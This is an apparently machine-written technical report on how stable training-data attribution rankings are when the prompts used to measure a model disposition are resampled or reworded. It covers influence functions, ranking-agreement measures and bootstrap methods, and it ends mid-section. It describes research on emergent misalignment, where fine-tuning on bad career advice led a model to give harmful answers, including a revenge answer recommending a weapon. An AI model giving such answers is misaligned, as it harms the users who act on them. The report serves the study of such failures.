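# Stability of training-data attributions for model dispositions when prompts are resampled or reworded

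## What is being attributed, and what can change the result

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to something the model does. It gives every training document a score, and usually ranks the documents from most to least responsible. Developers use these rankings to trace an unwanted behaviour to its source and to choose which data to drop before retraining. Researchers use them to study how models generalise.

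Much of the work on attribution starts from a single output, such as one answer to one question. But many behaviours that matter for safety are dispositions, tendencies that show only as an average over many prompts. Examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal of harmful requests and readiness to give dangerous advice. To attribute a disposition, a researcher writes or collects a finite list of prompts, the prompt set, to represent the prompt population, the much wider range of prompts about which the attribution should hold. Choosing other prompts, or rewording the same ones, might have changed the ranking of training documents, but few people have directly tested by how much.

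### A model trained on bad career advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 short conversations. In each, a user asks a sensible question about careers and the assistant gives wrong advice. For example, a customer service representative returning from a three-year break asks how to explain the gap at interviews, and the assistant recommends inventing a story about undercover work for an intelligence agency.

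The training changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to careers, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil or what the model would do as ruler of the world. On 44 such questions, about 45 per cent of its answers counted as harmful, whereas the original model had given acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a general one "emergent misalignment".

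All 5,900 conversations contain bad advice, but they may not be equally to blame. In another of them, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses in Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and the assistant suggests a free course for beginners, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious. Attribution should identify which conversations caused the harm. In this case, it ranked the undercover story near the top and the Scrum conversation near the bottom.

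Researchers estimate each conversation's effect from a model they have already trained, because measuring it directly would require retraining the model without that conversation and comparing the results. Doing this for each of 5,900 conversations would take 5,900 training runs, and doing it for all the training data of a full-sized model is infeasible.

### The influence function

The standard estimate comes from robust statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it up to language models of 52 billion parameters. For training document i and prompt p it reads:

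s(i, p) = −∇fₚ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's trained parameters, and fₚ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on prompt p. The gradient of fₚ, written ∇fₚ, is the direction of parameter change that strengthens the behaviour fastest. Lᵢ is the training loss on document i, which measures how badly the model predicts that document. Training on the document lowers this loss by moving the parameters against ∇Lᵢ, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

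The inverse of the Hessian, H, sits between the two gradients. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters and enlarges it where the data hardly constrains them. The result, s(i, p), is the per-prompt score. A positive score means that giving document i more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour on prompt p. In the many papers where f is a loss, the sign is reversed.

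To construct fₚ for free text, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten completions for each prompt and had a second language model grade each from 0 to 9 for how well it accorded with human values. They then subtracted the prompt's average grade from each grade and weighted each completion's gradient by the difference. Completions graded above and below the average therefore get weights with opposite signs, and whatever all ten have in common, such as being in English or offering advice, tends to cancel.

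Nobody can compute H exactly at this scale, since for seven billion parameters it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each with a pair of much smaller matrices. A deeper problem is that the derivation assumes training has settled at a single best set of parameters, which is not true of large networks. They therefore interpret the formula as estimating how the trained model would shift if document i were given more weight while the model's outputs and parameters stayed close to their current values. This is a more local effect than that of retraining.

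Gradient similarity takes less compute than the influence function because it leaves out H. It scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the behaviour gradient, often using their cosine. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that this score corresponds to the effect of one extra training step on the document, whereas the influence function corresponds to the effect of re-optimising the whole model. In a small image classifier for which they could compute both accurately, the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. On the bad-advice data, by contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC and gradient similarity largely agreed. Whether gradient similarity is a good substitute for the influence function seems to depend on the case.

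### From one prompt to a disposition

An attribution score for one prompt reflects everything about that prompt. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a misaligned model how to get revenge on someone. Its answer recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law in passing. Influence functions traced the answer largely to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, with little about malice.

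Averaging over prompts is the usual remedy. The disposition score of document i is the mean of its per-prompt scores over the m prompts in the set:

S(i) = (1/m) Σₚ s(i, p)

The k documents with the highest disposition scores form the top-k list, which is what most people read and act on. Averaging scores across prompts dilutes the effect of features peculiar to each prompt, but not of features that all the prompts share. If all 44 questions were misspelt pleas for help, documents written in that style could score higher on every question, which would raise their average scores.

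In practice, the averaging often happens before scoring. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library, used in the bad-advice study, that can average the behaviour gradients of all the prompts and score each document once against the mean. Because the formula is linear in the behaviour gradient, this score equals the mean of the separate per-prompt scores. The equality fails when each prompt's gradient is first scaled to length one, as in a per-prompt cosine, because prompts with large gradients then lose the extra weight they carry in a plain average. Even when the equality holds, a run that saves only the mean gradient does not keep the per-prompt scores needed to see how far the ranking depends on particular prompts.

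### What can move a ranking

Seven choices go into a disposition score, and changing any of them can reorder the documents.

| What varies | Where it enters the score | In the career-advice case |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Which scores go into the mean | 44 questions |
| Their wording | The behaviour gradient of each prompt | One phrasing per question |
| Their source: the author, benchmark, user log or generating model that produced them | Whatever all the prompts have in common | Two earlier papers on emergent misalignment |
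| The sampled completions | The behaviour measure fₚ | Ten per prompt |
| The judge | The weight on each completion | Qwen 3 32B, grading from 0 to 9 |
| The training seed | The parameters θ, and so every gradient | Starting values and order of the examples |
| The attribution method | The treatment of H and any normalisation | EK-FAC or cosine similarity |

This report covers how attributions respond to changes in the prompts, their wording and their source, which some studies test directly. For refusal, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) includes three additional samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, drawn with different random seeds to see how much the influence rankings vary.

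The other four choices matter because their effects can be mistaken for effects of the prompts. New prompts always bring new completions, so some of the difference between two prompt sets would also appear between two runs of the same prompts. Changing the judge is a smaller worry in the bad-advice case, where grades from Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at about 0.9, although that is agreement about completions, not training documents. Changing the seed can produce a different model from identical training data, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. *f-INE* (2025) documents influence scores that shift when only the order of the training data changes.

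The choice of attribution method can make a large difference to the result. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, produced moderately correlated rankings. The correlation between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task.

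Li and colleagues argue that attribution methods differ in what they measure as well as in approximation error, and that the choice of f alone can decide the result. They planted two kinds of fault, wrong answers and mismatched explanations, in a set of science questions and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mixture. When f measured the model's preference for a particular answer, attribution found the wrong-answer examples well, scoring 0.64 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. When f measured the loss on the explanation, the same methods scored 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better than the answer preference. Both rankings are legitimate because they concern different behaviours. A test of how prompts affect attribution therefore has to hold f and the method fixed, or the effect of changing either could be mistaken for an effect of the prompts.

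### Repeatable, specific, correct

If two prompt sets give nearly the same top-k list, the ranking is repeatable, but it may not be specific or correct. A ranking is specific if its top documents rank high for this disposition and not for everything. One can check this with a negative control, a set of prompts unrelated to the disposition. A ranking is correct if the documents have the effect that their scores predict, which one can check by removing them and retraining.

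A ranking can be repeatable without being specific to the behaviour, because some documents score well for unrelated reasons. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences from which small models had learned particular facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences per fact mentioned both of the things the fact connects. Another 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. The team blames their high ranking on scaling every gradient to the same length, which magnifies a single mention in a very short text. This kind of artefact will recur with every new sample of prompts.

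A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with some 230 harmless ones, then tested whether attribution methods could identify which examples had caused the models' harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone had left the models safe, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. The methods based on influence functions ranked a harmful example first in at most 21 per cent of cases, and in fewer than 8 per cent for one of the two models. In one case, two of these methods attributed instructions for insider trading to the same plain-language explanation of linear regression.

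*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, makes the same distinction between reliability and agreement. Two methods can each reproduce their own rankings across seeds and checkpoints while disagreeing about which training tasks matter. Quirke and colleagues tested attribution methods by retraining a small model 400 times on different subsets of its data and comparing the outcomes with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.98 for a method that differentiates through the entire training run, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar, a compressed method built for very large datasets. Adding prompts reduces the noise from choosing prompts, but it doesn't correct an error that the method makes on every prompt.

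Repeatability is still worth testing first because the test requires no retraining. If two prompt sets from the same population give contradictory rankings, at least one ranking is wrong for that population.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) provides evidence on the other two properties. Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested 15 grammatical phenomena, each on several hundred pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they ranked about 2.4 million training sentences, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction itself, and retrained. Accuracy on pairs not used for the ranking fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing 60,000 comparable random sentences. The drop was larger than with random removal for every phenomenon in all five models, which is good evidence that the highest-ranked sentences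 causally affected accuracy. The effect was also specific, since removing a phenomenon's own sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's sentences. Neither result shows whether ranking with a different few hundred pairs would have selected the same 60,000 sentences.

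## Measuring how far two document rankings agree

Two prompt sets written for the same disposition will almost never rank the training documents identically, so a researcher needs a number for how far the rankings agree. The same pair of rankings can score high on one common measure and low on another, because some measures use only the top of the list while others weight every document equally.

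### Counting shared documents

The simplest measures compare two top-k lists, A and B, and ignore everything below them. The shared fraction is the number of documents in both lists divided by k:

o = |A ∩ B| / k

The Jaccard index divides the same count by the number of distinct documents in the two lists together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For two lists of equal length that share a fraction o of their documents, the Jaccard index is J = o/(2 − o), so o = 2J/(1 + J). J is lower than o unless both are 0 or 1, and it is easy to misread as the percentage of shared documents. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), for instance, describes a Jaccard index of 0.94 as a 94 per cent overlap, although the lists shared about 97 per cent of their documents.

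Even two lists drawn at random share some documents. If each contains a fraction q of the corpus, then on average a fraction q of each list also appears in the other, which gives a Jaccard index of about q/(2 − q).

For refusal, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a Jaccard index of 0.667 between two top-50 lists drawn from 200 training examples. The lists therefore share 40 examples, or a fraction of 0.8. This is far above chance, since two random lists of 50 would share 12.5 examples on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.14, and would rarely share more than 18. But random lists of 160 would also have a Jaccard index of about 0.667. One can correct for this by computing (o − q)/(1 − q), where o is the observed shared fraction and q is the fraction expected by chance, here 0.25. The corrected score is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists, and for these two lists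 it is 0.73.

Neither measure accounts for the order within the lists or for how far a missing document has fallen. A document that slips from rank 50 to rank 51 reduces the measured agreement as much as one that drops to the bottom. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object that two top-ten lists with the same documents in opposite order would count as very close.

### Correlating the whole list

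Rank correlations use all n documents. Spearman's ρ starts from dᵢ, the difference between document i's ranks in the two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of documents. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and both average 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, since (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, and it tends to be the smaller number. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) compares its influence estimates with the results of leaving out each example and retraining. For a neural network trained on newsgroup posts, it reports a Spearman correlation of 0.85, a Kendall correlation of 0.71 and a Jaccard index of 0.67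 for the top 30 per cent. Because the three measures give different values for the same agreement, it makes no sense to compare one study's Spearman correlation with another's Jaccard index.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii point out in *Generalized Distances between Rankings* that neither correlation gives special weight to position in the list. Swapping the first and second documents lowers each correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two.

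This is why a correlation can be close to 1 while the top of the list changes completely. For example, if two rankings of the 5,900 career-advice conversations are identical except that the top 50 and the next 50 trade places, the two top-50 lists share no conversations, yet Spearman's ρ is 0.99999.

Two rankings can correlate strongly overall and still disagree about which documents belong at the top. Suppose the scores from two prompt sets follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The two rankings then share about 77 per cent of their top quarter, 69 per cent of their top tenth and only 54 per cent of their top hundredth. Most documents lie far from the cutoff and stay on the same side of it, and their broad order keeps the correlation high. But which documents make a short list depends on the few near the cutoff, whose scores may differ by less than the noise. If a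 handful of documents score far above the rest, the top will be steadier than these figures suggest.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured both kinds of agreement for small classifiers of handwritten characters. They varied the training run rather than the test inputs, so their figures show how the two measures can differ but not how changing prompts affects agreement. When only the model's starting values changed, gradient cosine scores on one dataset had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82, but the top tenths of the rankings shared only 35 per cent of their examples. The gap was much smaller in one case from the neuron-based selection study mentioned above, with a correlation of 0.999 and a Jaccard index of 0.92, though about 8,000 of the 200,000 selected documents still differed.

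Spearman's ρ can also be low when the top of the ranking barely changes. Most training documents probably have little to do with any one disposition, so their scores are near zero and their order is mostly noise. If the top 50 conversations kept their places and the other 5,850 were in random order, ρ would average about 0.03, although anyone reading the top 50 would see no change. K and Søgaard's results for influence functions partly fit this pattern. When the order of the training data changed, the correlation on one dataset was 0.07, but the top tenths shared 33 per cent of their examples, about three times the chance level.

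### Giving more weight to the top

Rank-biased overlap is a compromise between the two approaches. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which are often incomplete and have only some items in common. At each depth d, one computes the agreement A_d, the fraction of documents that the first d places of the two lists share. The measure is a weighted average over all depths:

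RBO = (1 − φ) Σ_d φ^(d−1) A_d

The persistence φ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. It is the probability that an imagined reader moves on from each document to the next, so the reader gets through 1/(1 − φ) documents on average. Setting φ to 1 − 1/k puts about 85 per cent of the weight on the first k ranks, so 0.9 suits a list of 10 documents and 0.98 suits a list of 50.

The chance level is roughly 1/((1 − φ)n). With φ at 0.98, it is below 0.01 for 5,900 documents but about 0.25 for 200, so a value of 0.3 is far above chance in the first case and only slightly above it in the second. When only the top of each ranking is available, Webber and colleagues show how to compute lower and upper limits for the full value. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that reports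 both limits. The main drawback of the measure is that its values have no simple interpretation. A value of 0.7 doesn't mean that the lists share 70 per cent of anything, and the value for the same two lists changes with φ.

Fagin and colleagues took a different route and adapted Kendall's pair counting to top-k lists. Their distance considers every pair of documents that appear in either list and adds a penalty for each conflict:

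- If both documents appear in both lists, the penalty is 0 when the order agrees and 1 when it doesn't.
- If both appear in one list and only one of them in the other, the second list must rank the one it contains higher. The penalty is 1 if the first list has them the other way round, and otherwise 0.
- If each document appears in a different list, the lists must disagree, and the penalty is 1.
- If both appear in one list and neither in the other, nobody can tell how the second list would order them. The penalty is a constant c, which is 0 for an optimistic comparison and 1/2 for a neutral one.

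With z shared documents, the sum comes to

K = (k − z)((2 + c)k − cz + 1 − c) + I − R

where I is the number of shared pairs in opposite orders and R is the sum of the ranks of all the documents that appear in only one list. For the lists (1, 2) and (1, 3), the only conflict is between documents 2 and 3, so K = 1. The distance is largest, at k² + ck(k − 1), when the lists have nothing in common. Dividing by that maximum gives a figure between 0 and 1, where 0 means identical lists. This distance ignores everything that happens below rank k, and within the lists it treats a swap at the top like a swap at the bottom.

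The table gives the measures' values for three hypothetical changes in the ranking of 5,900 conversations, with k = 50, φ = 0.98 and c = 1/2.

| Change | Shared in top 50 | Spearman | Kendall | Rank-biased overlap | Top-k Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 50 and the next 50 trade places | 0 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| The top 50 stay and the rest are in random order | 50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0 |
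| The top 50 reverse their order | 50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Only rank-biased overlap gives some credit in the first row, because it also looks below rank 50, where the displaced documents reappear.

### Choosing k

The best way to choose k is by how the list will be used. Xu and Wu tested whether influence scores could find mislabelled images, and set k to the number of labels they had flipped, which ranged from 12 to 51. When there isn't a known set of items to find, k can be the number of documents that someone will read or delete.

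Very short lists give coarse results, because replacing one document in a list of ten lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.82. Long lists increase the overlap expected by chance. Between these extremes, the effect of the list length k is hard to predict. *RACE* (2026) ranks a language model's neurons, rather than documents, by their importance for programming problems, and compares the top neurons selected using ten problems with those selected using all 378. In the feed-forward layers, the Jaccard index was 0.58 for the top 1 per cent of neurons, 0.64 for the top 5 per cent and 0.67 for the top 10 per cent. In the attention layers, it was 0.71 at all three cutoffs.

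### Ties

Gradient-based scores rarely tie by chance, but exact duplicates in the training data should get the same score, and rounding or simple word-overlap methods can produce many more ties. Ties are common in web search. Corsi and Urbano (2024) found in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that 26 per cent of documents in several years of web search evaluation data had the same score as another document.

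Software often breaks ties by document number. This inflates agreement, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both rankings. Breaking ties at random avoids the bias but adds noise. Corsi and Urbano instead use a simple formula to average over every possible order of the tied documents. If three documents tie for ranks 49 to 51, each counts as two-thirds of a member of the top 50.

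That average suits comparisons with a reference ranking. With two prompt sets, neither ranking is the reference. For this case, Corsi and Urbano offer a second version of rank-biased overlap that corrects for the information lost through ties. The equivalent for Kendall's correlation is τ_b, a standard option in statistical software.

### Scores that can be positive or negative

A document can suppress a disposition as well as promote it. In the career-advice study, Paulo and colleagues found that training on high-scoring conversations raised the rate of misaligned answers and training on low-scoring ones lowered it. A full comparison would match the top k documents in one ranking with the top k in the other, and do the same for the bottom k. Ranking documents by the absolute size of their scores is a poor substitute, because a document that switched from strongest promoter to strongest suppressor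 would keep its place.

None of these measures depends on where zero falls in the ranking. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gives an example of two language models that rank six retrieved passages in the same order but disagree on whether two of them help or harm the answer. Zhou also tested whether such patterns repeat by measuring how similar the models were on each half of the questions. In two sets of open-ended questions, the similarities based on rank order correlated at 0.60 and 0.83 across the halves, while those based on sign correlated at only 0.14 and 0.35. In a third set, which asked for true-or-false verdicts, the similarities based on sign repeated as well as those based on order. The passages were in the prompt, not the training data, so these figures don't carry over directly to training-data attribution. Still, anyone planning to delete "harmful" documents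 should check how many of them keep their sign under a second prompt set.

The meaning of the sign also varies between methods. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a positive score means that an example pushes the refusal policy further in the direction it already leans, which may or may not produce more refusals. Rescaling can also largely reverse a ranking. In the same paper, dividing each score by the size of the example's gradient produced scores that correlated at −0.80 with the original ones. These measures are worth computing only when both rankings use the same sign convention and scaling.

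### Deciding before seeing the results

With so many options, a researcher who chooses a measure after seeing the results can make a ranking look more or less stable. When K and Søgaard changed the order of the training data on one dataset, cosine scores had a higher Spearman correlation than dot-product scores (0.96 against 0.77) but a lower overlap in the top tenth (71 per cent against 82). A researcher could therefore present either method as the more stable one.

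The remedy is to decide in advance on one main measure, its k or φ, and how to treat ties and signs, and to label everything else as exploratory. Zhou similarly set the decision rules, the number of splits and the random seeds before analysing the results.

### Matching the measure to the use

When the rankings are used to choose examples to read, the most useful measure is often a simple count of shared documents, such as "seven of the top ten appear in both lists". Rank-biased overlap also accounts for order, which matters if people start at the top and stop partway down. Spearman's correlation provides very little information here.

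For filtering, the appropriate measure is the shared fraction or the Jaccard index at the exact cutoff, because every document above the cutoff is removed whatever its rank. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences out of about 2.4 million. Two random selections of that size would share about 1,500 sentences, for a Jaccard index of 0.013, so beating chance would show very little. It is more useful to know how many of the 60,000 deletions a second prompt set would repeat. If the cutoff is a number of words instead of documents, the two lists may contain different numbers of documents. The conversion between o and J then fails, and the share of words in common is a better measure.

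To compare whole sources, such as forums and textbooks, one can average the disposition scores within each source and correlate the two sets of averages. Every document counts towards its source's average, so a top-k list would discard most of the relevant data. With eight sources there are only 28 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers Kendall's τ by 0.07, so the averages should be reported alongside the correlation. They will often be steadier than single-document scores because some of the noise cancels. But a prompt that happens to favour legal language can raise the scores of all the legal documents at once, and averaging within the source won't remove that shift.

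## Bootstrapping and splitting the prompt set

Comparing two rankings of the training documents requires two prompt sets, and most studies have only one. A researcher can split that set in half, or draw many new sets from it at random with replacement, and rank the documents again with each resulting set. Both procedures estimate how much the ranking depends on which prompts were in the set. They can't show how the ranking would change with prompts from another author or benchmark, because they only reuse the original prompts.

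### Saving a score for every prompt

Both procedures need the per-prompt scores s(i, p), so the researcher should save them in a score matrix, with one row per training document and one column per prompt. The average of row i is the disposition score S(i). A new prompt set then only changes the weights on the columns:

S*(i) = (1/m) Σₚ wₚ s(i, p)

Here wₚ is the number of times prompt p appears in the new set of m prompts. Resampling doesn't require running the model again. In the career-advice study, 5,900 conversations and 44 prompts would make a matrix of 259,600 numbers, or about one megabyte, and ranking the conversations a thousand times would take seconds.

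Quirke and colleagues describe two ways to use the Bergson library. It can stream through the training data and keep only each document's scores on prompts fixed in advance, which takes little storage however large the dataset is. It can also store the training gradients on disk, so researchers can score new prompts later.

The prompts' gradients may take up more storage than the scores. For a model with seven billion parameters, one uncompressed gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 44 of them take more than 600 gigabytes. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters and compressing the gradients further. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can divide the prompts at random into 10 to 20 equal blocks, save only the average gradient of each block, and treat each block as a single prompt. Ten blocks allow 126 different splits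 into halves, and twenty allow 92,378. With only the averages saved, the researcher can't later tell which prompt in a block caused an odd result.

Reweighting the columns gives the right answer only if a prompt's scores don't depend on the other prompts in the set. Weights based on judge grades can break this condition. In the career-advice study, each completion's weight is its grade minus the average for the same prompt, so no column depends on the other prompts. If the weights used the average grade over all 44 prompts instead, they would change with every new set, and the researcher would have to save a score for each completion and rebuild the columns each time. Resampling completions as well as prompts requires the same steps, because it changes each prompt's average grade. A prompt whose ten completions all get the same grade produces a column of zeros. That column should stay in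 the matrix, since the prompt population presumably contains other prompts like it.

Scaling each prompt's gradient to length one causes no problem, because the length depends only on that prompt. Scaling the averaged gradient is also fine, because it multiplies every document's score by the same number. But TrackStar, the compressed method mentioned earlier, approximates H by mixing statistics from the prompts' gradients with statistics from the training data, so strictly, the approximation needs to be recomputed for every new prompt set.

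Some scores aren't averages over prompts. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the whole prompt set to fit a regression that predicts refusal from 75 internal features of the model, then estimates how each training example would shift the regression's coefficients. Each new prompt set requires a new regression, but the regression has an exact formula, so refitting would take little compute for anyone who had saved each training example's effect on every prompt's features and refusal score.

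### What counts as one prompt

The bootstrap should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt together with all its rewordings and completions. If each of the 44 questions came in five phrasings, resampling the 220 phrasings separately would treat them as independent evidence. When the phrasings of a question give nearly identical scores, this would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

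In Zhou's study of retrieved passages, pairs of language models disagreed on whether a passage helped or harmed the answer in 33.3 per cent of 3,206 comparisons. The comparisons came from just 100 questions, so Zhou resampled whole questions and obtained a 95 per cent interval of 28.3 to 37.7 per cent. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given an interval of roughly 31.7 to 35.0 per cent, about a third as wide.

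The researcher also has to decide whether the mix of prompts is fixed. Paulo and colleagues sort their 44 questions into three types: everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. If the proportions of these types are part of the disposition's definition, the researcher should resample or split within each type to preserve them, and the result then applies only to that mix.

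### Random halves

Split-half agreement comes from a simple procedure:

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into two equal halves, within each type if the mix is fixed.
2. Average each document's scores over each half, and rank the documents twice.
3. Compute the agreement measure chosen in advance.
4. Repeat with about 1,000 new shuffles, and report the median and the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

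A small invented example shows why the last step is necessary. Four documents have the following scores on six prompts.

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.33 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

The correlation between rankings from two halves of the prompt set depends heavily on how the prompts are split. The order is A, B, D, C on the odd-numbered prompts and C, B, D, A on the even-numbered ones. Spearman's correlation between these rankings is −0.8, which, on its own, would suggest that the ranking is very unstable. Splitting the same prompts into the first three and the last three gives A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D, with a correlation of 0.4. Six prompts can be split into two halves in only ten ways, and across all ten the correlation ranges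 from −0.8 to 0.77, with a median of 0.32.

The odd-even split is so bad because A does well on odd prompts and C on even ones. This could easily happen in a real prompt set, for example if its author alternated between questions and instructions.

All the splits reuse the same prompts, so the range across them isn't a confidence interval. Running 10,000 splits instead of 1,000 makes the median more precise but adds no information about the prompt population. The median also understates the agreement to expect between full-sized sets, because each split compares sets half that size. The next section corrects for this.

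Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, provide a good model for reporting such results. To estimate how well simulated respondents could possibly match noisy human rankings of 22 survey questions, they split 1,161 human respondents into random halves 1,000 times and reported the median correlation between halves with its 95 per cent range. The correlation was 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) when they ranked the questions by average answer, and 0.35 (0.05 to 0.60) when they ranked them by the difference between conservatives and liberals. The same calculation works for attributions if prompts replace respondents and documents replace questions. Both figures came from the same people, so the number of respondents alone doesn't determine how stable a ranking is.

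Paulo and colleagues ran a related check for a disposition. They computed influence from only half of their evaluation questions, filtered the training data accordingly, retrained, and tested the models on all the questions. The results looked the same as with the full set. This is encouraging for data filtering, but the check compared the behaviour of retrained models rather than the attributions themselves, and two quite different lists of conversations could have similar effects.

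### Reliability

A split throws away some precision by halving the set. The full matrix allows a more direct estimate, which starts by dividing each score into four parts:

s(i, p) = μ + dᵢ + qₚ + eᵢₚ

The overall average score is μ. The ranking should reflect the document effect dᵢ, which is how far document i's average score over the whole prompt population differs from μ. The prompt effect qₚ raises or lowers every document's score by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking. The remaining term, eᵢₚ, is the document-by-prompt part, which is large when documents' relative scores vary from prompt to prompt, as with A and C above.

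Averaging over m prompts divides the variance of the document-by-prompt part by m. Reliability is the share of the variance in disposition scores that comes from the documents themselves:

R = σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_e²/m)

R is also roughly the expected correlation between these disposition scores and those from a fresh set of m prompts drawn from the same population. Psychologists call the same formula Cronbach's alpha and use it to check whether the items of a questionnaire measure one thing.

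To estimate R, first compute V, the variance of the disposition scores across documents. In the example V is 1.17. Then subtract each row's average and each column's average from every cell, add back the overall average, and square and sum the results. Dividing by (n − 1)(m − 1), where n is the number of documents, gives an estimate of σ_e², here 6.54. The noise in a disposition score therefore has a variance of 6.54/6, or 1.09, and

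R = 1 − 1.09/1.17 = 0.07

Nearly all the variation between the four averages could have come from the choice of prompts. With so few documents and prompts, the estimate is very rough and can even be negative, in which case one reports zero.

R describes the whole list, so it can hide large differences in how much each document's scores vary. Across the prompts, the variance is 15.5 for A, 0.4 for D and 0 for B. A few documents with extreme scores can also make R high even when the order of the rest is mostly noise.

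With one score per cell, we also can't separate the real differences between prompts in eᵢₚ from the randomness of the sampled completions. Zhou had the same problem when dividing up the variance in how much passages helped different models, where the largest component, 37.1 per cent, also included any noise. Generating a second, independent batch of completions for each prompt and scoring the documents again would solve this. If the two batches disagree as much as two different prompts do, more completions per prompt may help more than R alone suggests.

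### The bootstrap

To find out how certain the position of a single document is, one can use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates drawing new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the m in the set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all.
2. Compute S*(i) for every document with the new weights, and rank the documents.
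3. Record each document's rank and whether it entered the top-k list.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
5. For each document, report the inclusion frequency, which is the share of draws in which it entered the top-k list, and a rank interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its ranks.

With 1,000 random resamples, an inclusion frequency near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from the random sampling alone. The six-prompt example needs no random sampling, because one can count all 46,656 possible ordered resamples. The table divides tied places equally between the tied documents.

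| Document | Disposition score | Ranked first | In the top two | 95 per cent rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.50 | 64% | 67% | 1 to 4 |
| B | 4.00 | 14% | over 99% | 1 to 2 |
| C | 3.33 | 22% | 33% | 1 to 4 |
| D | 2.00 | 0% | 0% | 3 to 4 |

A has the highest score, but it falls outside the top two in a third of the draws. B is almost always in the top two, though rarely first. A may still be the most influential document across the prompt population, but six prompts aren't enough to tell. Someone choosing two documents to read or delete could be confident only about B.

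Attribution researchers already use the bootstrap to put confidence intervals on a method's accuracy. *LoRIF* (2026) tests a method by removing 50 training examples one at a time and retraining. It then resamples its 487 test passages 10,000 times to get an interval for the average agreement between predicted and actual effects. Quirke and colleagues resampled their 400 retrained models for a similar interval. Such intervals can be narrow even if document ranks change a great deal from one prompt set to another.

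### Why bootstrap rankings agree too well

It is tempting to measure stability by correlating the bootstrap rankings with each other. This gives figures that are much too high.

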